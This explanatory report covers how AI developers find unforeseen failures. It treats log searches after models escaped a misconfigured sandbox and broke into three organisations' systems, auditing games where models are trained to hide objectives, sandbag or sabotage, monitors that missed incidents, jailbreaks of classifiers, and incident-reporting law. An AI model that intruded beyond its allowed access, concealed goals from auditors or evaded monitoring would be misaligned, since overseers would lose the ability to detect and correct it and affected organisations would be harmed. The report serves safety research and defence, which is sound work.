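Adding examples of a newly found failure to a monitor's instructions can improve or worsen detection. It helped two older models detect cheating, but at a false positive rate of 5%, GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the model focus on particular tricks at the expense of its broader judgement.

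### Six runs in 141,006

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff then searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. They began on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July they had identified six runs in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's own monitoring had missed these incidents. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open.

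The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence had been in stored records for about three months. Staff found it in about a day once they learned from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling works for common failures, but these six runs occurred at a rate of about one in 23,500. A review of a random tenth of the records would have had only a 47% chance of including any of them.

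These were test logs, not users' conversations, and Anthropic does not say it had searched them with Clio or hierarchical summarisation, so the incidents don't show that either tool would have failed. They still show the value of keeping complete records, since a later search can find what the original monitoring missed. Anthropic has since built a classifier that stops a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, and has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

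### What people overlook or cannot see

Reviewers can dismiss the right evidence even when a search finds it. Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

Recognising harm in a group of conversations may be harder, because the group's title describes a subject and the users may be happy. Tamkin and colleagues list a group about dreams, consciousness and altered states as an example of ordinary use, and nothing suggests that those conversations were harmful. But some people wrote to OpenAI in 2025 to say that ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe, and their conversations might have ended up in a group with a similar title. To recognise the harm, an analyst would have had to suspect that some of these users were losing touch with reality.

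Privacy rules also exclude some usage from analysis. Clio's safety searches cover only part of the traffic from developers who build on Claude, and they exclude trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. These exclusions protect people, and Platformer points out that another company could use a tool like Clio for advertising or surveillance. But a failure confined to the excluded traffic would not appear in the results, however common it was.

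Outsiders have to rely on examples that the developers select. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to monitor evaluations properly, but only after discovering that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Neither Tamkin and colleagues nor Sumers and colleagues describe a harm that their search missed and somebody found later. Without a count of such misses, nobody outside Anthropic can estimate what share of unlisted harms either method finds.

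## Audits in which the investigators do not know what is wrong

Researchers can plant failures in a model to count how many an open-ended search misses. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. This resembles keeping some kinds of failure out of a classifier's training data, but it also tests the investigators' judgement about what to look for.

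### Four teams and a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models even where people would dislike the result. A model might plausibly acquire this objective by accident, because developers train models partly on scores from reward models, which predict what people would prefer and are sometimes wrong. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, which draws on interviews with two of the researchers, they taught the model that reward models have 52 biases, all fictional. One was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish.

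*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3, an openly available model. The model first learned from invented documents describing the biases, then learned to exploit most of those biases in its answers, and finally learned to conceal the objective under hostile questioning. Concealment was part of the objective because one of the invented biases was that reward models give lower scores to answers that admit flaws in training. The replica also exploited five biases it had only seen described, which suggests it had learned a general aim as well as particular habits.

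Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams for what Marks described as a few days' work. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

The available techniques included behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when writing as the assistant, so researchers also had it write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed the objective.

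Shah and colleagues attribute the successes largely to the samples of training data, which included documents about the biases. A team that searched the samples well could read about the objective. Investigators of a real flaw may have no such document. The flattering GPT-4o update apparently resulted from the balance between reward signals, and a search of its training text would probably not have turned up a description of the fault. It is also unclear from the game whether weights or data alone would have been enough, because the same three teams had both.

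Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that methods needing only outside access also did poorly at detecting models that hid their abilities by imitating a weaker model.

A technique that reveals a flaw in one model may not reveal the same flaw in another. Having the original model write as the user revealed something about its biases in 1.2% of samples, and a related technique, having it describe the assistant in the third person, did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero for the Llama replica.

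### Auditors that can start afresh

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. One agent, which had chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

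Pooling helped less than one might expect, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would have a 43% chance of including a success. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or some correct findings got lost when the researchers combined them. The single and pooled success rates may also somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it.

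A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model with one flaw can't show whether it works on other flaws, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 flaws in the models for *AuditBench*. These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The team taught each flaw through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

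The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. In each run it questioned a model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens, and made ten guesses about the flaw. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text), with a helper that writes prompts | 58.0% |
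| User sampling (the model writes the user's message), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's answer), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier audits by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (changing the model's activations to make it more honest) | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. Without it, the auditor never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying many different things. This is encouraging for finding unforeseen failures because it doesn't require a good guess about the flaw.

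However, success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the flaw from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat.

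Text completion with a helper found the flaw in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the other models. A model that learned about its flaw from documents may well reproduce something similar when it continues a document, so this tool partly exploits the way the researchers planted the flaws.

Tools that read or alter activations also had uneven effects. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group but lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession.

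Success also varied by flaw. Ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because the models showed these in everyday answers. It rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or alter activations helped find this flaw. User sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

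The results with Petri are the most relevant to wrong predictions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that expands short seed instructions into long test conversations. The default seeds used in AuditBench mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, which none of the 14 flaws closely resembles. In 64 runs on the model that defers to users, auditors found the flaw 41 times with summaries of Petri's conversations, up from 17 with chat alone. But for the model with strong views on animal welfare, the count fell from 60 to 37.

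Auditors who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only chat, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Evidence gathered by looking for the wrong dangers had led them to do less investigating of their own.

Auditors also mistook an unfamiliar flaw for a familiar one. One model becomes drastically peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but auditors took it for sycophancy.

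All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted flaw, so the benchmark measures recall but not the false positive rate. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and would have to investigate ten guesses even if the model were sound.

### Hints about what to look for

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman had two hours to judge the results, which he also does in real audits. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

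Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, and the researchers had not trained the models to hide it, but Petri's report and average scores identified only one of the three sabotaging models. Petri's notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined the results of thousands of conversations, many of which showed other, more erratic misbehaviour. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. One useful score was for "unprompted bizarre behavior", a category broad enough to cover problems that nobody has named. The benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and Treutlein and colleagues think Petri would have succeeded on its own if the benign models had behaved better.

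Other researchers give their auditors smaller hints. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors do not know which subject a model secretly favours, but they are told to look for a preference. They have much less to search through than someone who must also consider sabotage, dishonesty and bad code.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) gave their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, no list of possible flaws and allowed it to conclude that there was none. They used the 14 AuditBench models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They trained a separate copy of the original Llama model to imitate each one's answers to ordinary questions. The copies picked up the flaw more readily than the habit of hiding it. In each trial, the auditor read three answers to questions that pressed a model about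 hidden goals. It identified at least the general topic of the flaw in 78% of trials with the copies and 38% of trials with the models they imitated.

The method can work even when the training answers don't show the flaw. Copies of the model that grew more enthusiastic over a conversation were trained only on single answers, which can't show that change. Even so, their answers acknowledged the flaw more than 80% of the time at the peak.

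To check for false alarms, the team also made a copy of a model with no planted flaw. For 12 of the 14 flaws, this copy's answers looked like a confession at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, self-promotion and emotional bonding, the figure was 16.5%, compared with at least 97% for copies of the models that had those flaws. The method was much less effective when the original model had the stronger training against confession, or when the copy started from a different base model.

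*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a shorter audit in which the auditor briefly trains the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples. This can reveal a hidden behaviour even if nobody knows what triggers it, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

### Surprises in real models

Audits of real models have also found behaviours that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran its broad-searching agent on it. The agent's findings included what the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a tendency to drift into spiritual themes in long conversations. Probably nobody would have listed this as a danger in advance, so finding it is good evidence for open-ended auditing, though it's much less clear that the behaviour was harmful.

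*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's account of another finding, which was plainly dangerous. The models often obeyed harmful system prompts. A model told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web would order fentanyl and stolen identity data, and try hard to obtain weapons-grade nuclear material. Developers routinely test for harmful compliance, so this kind of failure was familiar, but the cause was surprising. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. The company did not think this was the whole explanation, and it needed several changes to its training to reduce the problem.

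AuditBench had an accidental flaw. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had an AI model scan 11,060 transcripts for any odd behaviour other than the planted one. In about a fifth of them, the audited model invented a reply from the user after finishing its own answer. The team traced this to a bug that, for one of the methods, had put users' messages in place of the assistant's answers in an average of 11.2% of training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of answers flagged on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

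Here nobody had chosen the flaw or known it existed. It was also very common and easy to recognise once someone looked. The scan also flagged other oddities, but the team could not reliably reproduce any of them, even with about 17,000 more samples.

Researchers have found more accidental flaws by searching systematically. Anthropic reports a method that starts from broad principles about a model's character and looks for kinds of ordinary questions that lead the model to break them. Across seven models and 12 principles, the method turned up sexist course names and enthusiastic recommendations for contraband in response to innocent requests. Someone has to write the principles, but they don't need to foresee how a model will break them.

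*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes one tool that finds unintended behaviour and another that traces it to the training data. For example, a model may argue against a statement because of how the user phrased it, even if the model can recognise that the statement is true. Anthropic has also compared the internal features of pairs of models. It found a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 that controls assertions of American superiority, and the Chinese model used for comparison had no counterpart. The method can't show whether a developer intended such a difference.

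### Planted flaws and unforeseen ones

The main objection to auditing games is that researchers choose the flaw and only the auditors don't know what it is. The flaw is therefore one that researchers can imagine, and it is strong enough for them to confirm its presence. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not be representative of those in real models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues add that deliberately training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of it, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a flaw that developed gradually throughout training.

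In AuditBench, the same auditor's average success with the same 14 flaws ranged from 22% to 51%, depending only on how the researchers trained the models. Nobody knows which version of the flaws, if any, an accidental one would resemble.

Auditing games can also be harder than real audits, because AuditBench models are trained not to admit their flaws, whereas accidental flaws are often easy to see. The auditor reliably found flattery using ordinary chat alone, so a blind audit might well have caught the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

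Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tested the objection on a real failure, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. They divided the incident into four kinds of misbehaviour. They found that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these, and that safety researchers had not singled them out as especially worrying. They then gave an auditing agent a general description of each kind, with little or no information about the incident, and the agent provoked all four in a publicly available model.

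The hardest of the four took far more attempts than the rest and used most of the computing. Letting the agents learn from earlier attempts cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of success on it by a factor of 2.2. So an auditor with enough computing can find rare and complicated misbehaviour after someone has described it. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether an auditor could have come up with the descriptions, which is what the people who anticipate risks had failed to do.

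Auditors also invent the situations in which they test a model, and these often look artificial. In a comparison cited by *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), 95% of Petri's audits seemed less realistic than the real transcripts paired with them. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and a flaw that depends on some detail of real use may never appear. The paper reports that auditors can make their tests considerably more realistic by using more computing power on each step and running the model in the same software real users have.

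## Safeguards built for biological weapons, and the arrival of cyber risk

A developer may be able to adapt safeguards built for one danger when a new one appears. Anthropic had long used classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make biological and chemical weapons. In early 2026 it trained a model that was far better at breaking into computers than its predecessors, and within months it adapted those classifiers to hacking. Its publications describe in some detail what it reused, although most of the figures come from Anthropic itself.

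### How constitutional classifiers work

A constitutional classifier is a guard model that Anthropic trains from a set of written rules called a constitution. The rules describe what Claude may and may not help with. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. Anthropic generates synthetic examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them. The procedure isn't specific to weapons, so in principle Anthropic can repeat it with rules about another subject.

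The first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also required 23.7% more computing power and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Outsiders whom Anthropic challenged to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many forbidden requests.

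The second version reads each reply together with the request that led to it, and works in two stages to save money. A probe, a very simple classifier, screens all traffic by reading activations that Claude has to compute anyway. It sends exchanges that look suspicious to a larger classifier, and the two together decide whether to block them. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users.

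In a hypothetical example, if the probe flags 2% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks 2.5% of those, the system wrongly blocks only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But the misses from each stage also add up. If the probe flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Harms that the probe does not detect never reach the stronger second-stage classifier.

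In a month of real traffic, the second version refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it would add about 1% to computing costs. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to defeat it, and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. These results are excellent, but they cover only the harms that the rules describe, and guard models generally do much worse on other harms.

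### The missing threshold

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the new version no longer covered hacking. On 24 February, staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. They discovered that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, includes the risk assessment that the policy requires. The assessment covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and the automation of AI research, and concludes that catastrophic risk remains low. A separate chapter on hacking reports more alarming results. The model solved all 35 challenges from one standard test on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure progress. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate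 network that would take an expert more than ten hours. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

The change was sudden. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a later version of that test, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of trials. In a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that new models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

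Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave organisations that maintain important software access for security work only. Anthropic based the decision on test results, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The company did have a formal scale for cyber risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets legal duties in California and the EU. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but needs people to carry out a large operation. A Tier 2 model can conduct operations entirely by itself and develop new attack methods. The cyber chapter of the April system card does not assign Mythos Preview to a tier. Its successor, Mythos 5, did slightly better on most tests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)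 for that model places it only in Tier 1. Anthropic writes that it chose to add further safeguards anyway because the scores were so high. By September, Mythos 5.1 produced Firefox exploits in 98% of trials, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version describes it as closer to Tier 2 but still in Tier 1.

Anthropic therefore responded to a risk that one framework left out and the other rated in its lower tier. This is encouraging, but it depended on managers being willing to delay a valuable product that they were free to release. The company had also been testing its models' hacking skills for some time, but it misjudged how soon those skills would become dangerous.

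A formal threshold can lead to much the same result. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers.

### What Anthropic reused

Opus 4.6 had no classifier that blocked hacking requests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored traffic with probes similar to those in its constitutional classifiers. It did not block flagged traffic, because it had vetted the users and wanted them to be able to do security work.

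Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, went to everyone. Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same two stages, a probe followed by a larger classifier, and Anthropic says they are modelled on the constitutional classifiers.

Anthropic could reuse the design but needed new training data. Engineers collected harmful conversations about hacking, expanded the set to imitate the attacks that worried them most, and added attacks generated by automated adversaries. They gave more weight to long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible. Anthropic does not mention a written constitution in its account of this training, so it is unclear whether the cyber classifiers began from rules as the weapons classifiers did.

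Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. Reusing the design probably saved time, but we can't tell how much without knowing how long a new design would have taken.

The adapted safeguards did well in tests. They flagged 407 of 410 runs in an exploit-writing test, after 27 turns on average. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, which had weaker cyber safeguards. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar protection. They succeeded on two individual tasks and found no universal jailbreak, although the rules prevented highly automated attacks.

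The UK's AI Security Institute made faster progress. Its testers got answers to single questions about hacking within hours, and about two days later they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack. They had not reliably completed long tasks by the launch. The institute warned that its testing period was too short to measure how robust the safeguards were.

Vetted access spread from cybersecurity to biology. Anthropic first used it for Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, then planned a similar programme that would let selected biologists use its strongest model without the biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations in either field can now apply. Another approach is to restrict what people can do with the model instead of who can use it. For example, Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a customer's code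 for flaws and suggest repairs, and it is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers.

There is less evidence about account enforcement. Anthropic lists retrospective analysis of misuse among Fable 5's defences, but does not say how much of that analysis came from its earlier work or how many accounts it acted against. When it announced Fable 5, Anthropic said it would begin keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. One reason was to detect attacks spread across many requests, which a classifier examining a single exchange could miss. The rule also closes a gap in Clio's safety searches, which had left out some organisations' data.

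### Defenders and attackers ask the same questions

Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so Anthropic could block a narrow set of weapons questions without affecting many users. Hacking is different, because a request to find a flaw in a program could come from someone who wants to fix it or from someone who wants to exploit it. The company had to decide which security work to allow, and it changed its mind within three months:

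| Kind of request | Example | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making a computer worm | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit | Blocked | Blocked |
| Dual use | Finding flaws in source code | Blocked | Allowed |
| Dual use | Finding flaws in a compiled program | Blocked | Blocked |

The distinction in the last two rows is practical, because defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program that a company ships. This rule will block some innocent users, such as a researcher examining an old program whose source code no longer exists, but applying it is easier than judging someone's intentions.

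Anthropic also deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifier is likely to reach only harmless material. To make blocks less frustrating, Anthropic usually has an older Opus model answer the request instead. This works only while the older model is safe enough to answer.

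Even so, Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The published figures on blocked use are these:

| Safeguards | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First constitutional classifiers | Extra refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% |
| Second version | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch | Sessions in which a classifier was triggered | Under 5% |
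| Fable 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1 | Fall in cybersecurity blocks | About 60% |
| Fable 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1 | Fall in biology blocks | About 40% |

Anthropic admits that it accepted many more false alarms to release Fable 5 sooner. But Fable 5's error rate was not necessarily a hundred times that of the earlier classifiers, because a session can contain many requests, some of the blocks were correct, and the figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into rival models.

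The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which reports that blocks fell by about 55% overall. If nearly all blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. It has not published the share of Fable's blocks that were mistakes, which outsiders would need to judge how much the blocks hinder legitimate users.

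The biology safeguards had to change as well. In June, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, partly because its models had become more useful for laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

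Fable 5 therefore passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In a later post, Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail. Progress has been slower than in cybersecurity, and Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic had predicted the right danger in biology but defined it too narrowly for later models.

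### The suspension of June 2026

The first public crisis over the new safeguards came within three days. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

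Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The incident response was effective but crude. The ability to retrain a classifier transferred well, since Anthropic closed the gap in under three weeks without replacing the model. The legal measure was a poor fit, because a user's nationality had nothing to do with the fault. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing this jailbreak as minor, but developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so the government had no obvious way to choose a proportionate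 response.

Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners only after the suspension. Their proposal rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic also set up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

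### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography posed a different problem because the danger came from discoveries made with the models as well as from what users might request. In July 2026, Anthropic still published such discoveries openly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

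The companies treated later findings much more cautiously. In a joint statement with Anthropic on 5 December 2026, OpenAI disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The statement describes no immediate threat to the public. British officials also examined the matter, and HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirming a new and valid discovery.

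The most useful preparation was the replacement of vulnerable encryption, which governments and companies had already begun because they expected quantum computers to break it eventually. The threat came sooner than they expected and from a different cause, but the remedy was the same. NIST had issued post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect those standards. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere had set a goal of completing the change by the start of 2031.

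But they had not finished applying it. OpenAI and Anthropic will now move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and critical systems sooner. Other large technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's call to speed up.

The companies and the government seem to have improvised much of the rest. Testing models for cryptographic ability before release was already established practice, and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But after the discoveries, the companies had to consult officials to settle what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked them to pause their research or limit it to small teams coordinating with the agency. The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar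 discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) takes this as apparent confirmation that the companies are continuing their research.

Both companies also said they were increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether this involves the cyber classifiers or something new. Legitimate and harmful work may be even harder to separate here than for software flaws, because cryptographers come to trust a system by repeatedly trying to break it.

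The preparation for quantum computers will remain useful only if AI does not also break the replacement algorithms. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, since the world was already changing its algorithms. He made an exception for AI undermining all the hard problems that cryptography depends on. HAWK shows that this concern is not purely theoretical, because its designers intended it for a world with quantum computers. A faster migration also cannot protect data that adversaries have already intercepted, and the NSA says they are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later.

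## Incident-reporting laws applied to incidents they did not foresee

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography, although none of the main AI incident-reporting laws seems to have required it. Those laws require a developer to notify an authority only if an event fits a legal definition. Legislators write that definition in advance, so they too can be wrong about which failures will matter.

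### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
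- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the Act applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate article applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable of the models that can do many kinds of task. Those providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

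SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

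SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of the ways the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company could argue that "foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody predicted, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

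New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition but sets a shorter deadline:

| | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
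| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | The same, plus 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
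| Near misses | No | No duty to report, but the developer may have to update its risk assessment | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model |
| Status in December 2026 | Uncertain | Legal duty in force; code voluntary | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

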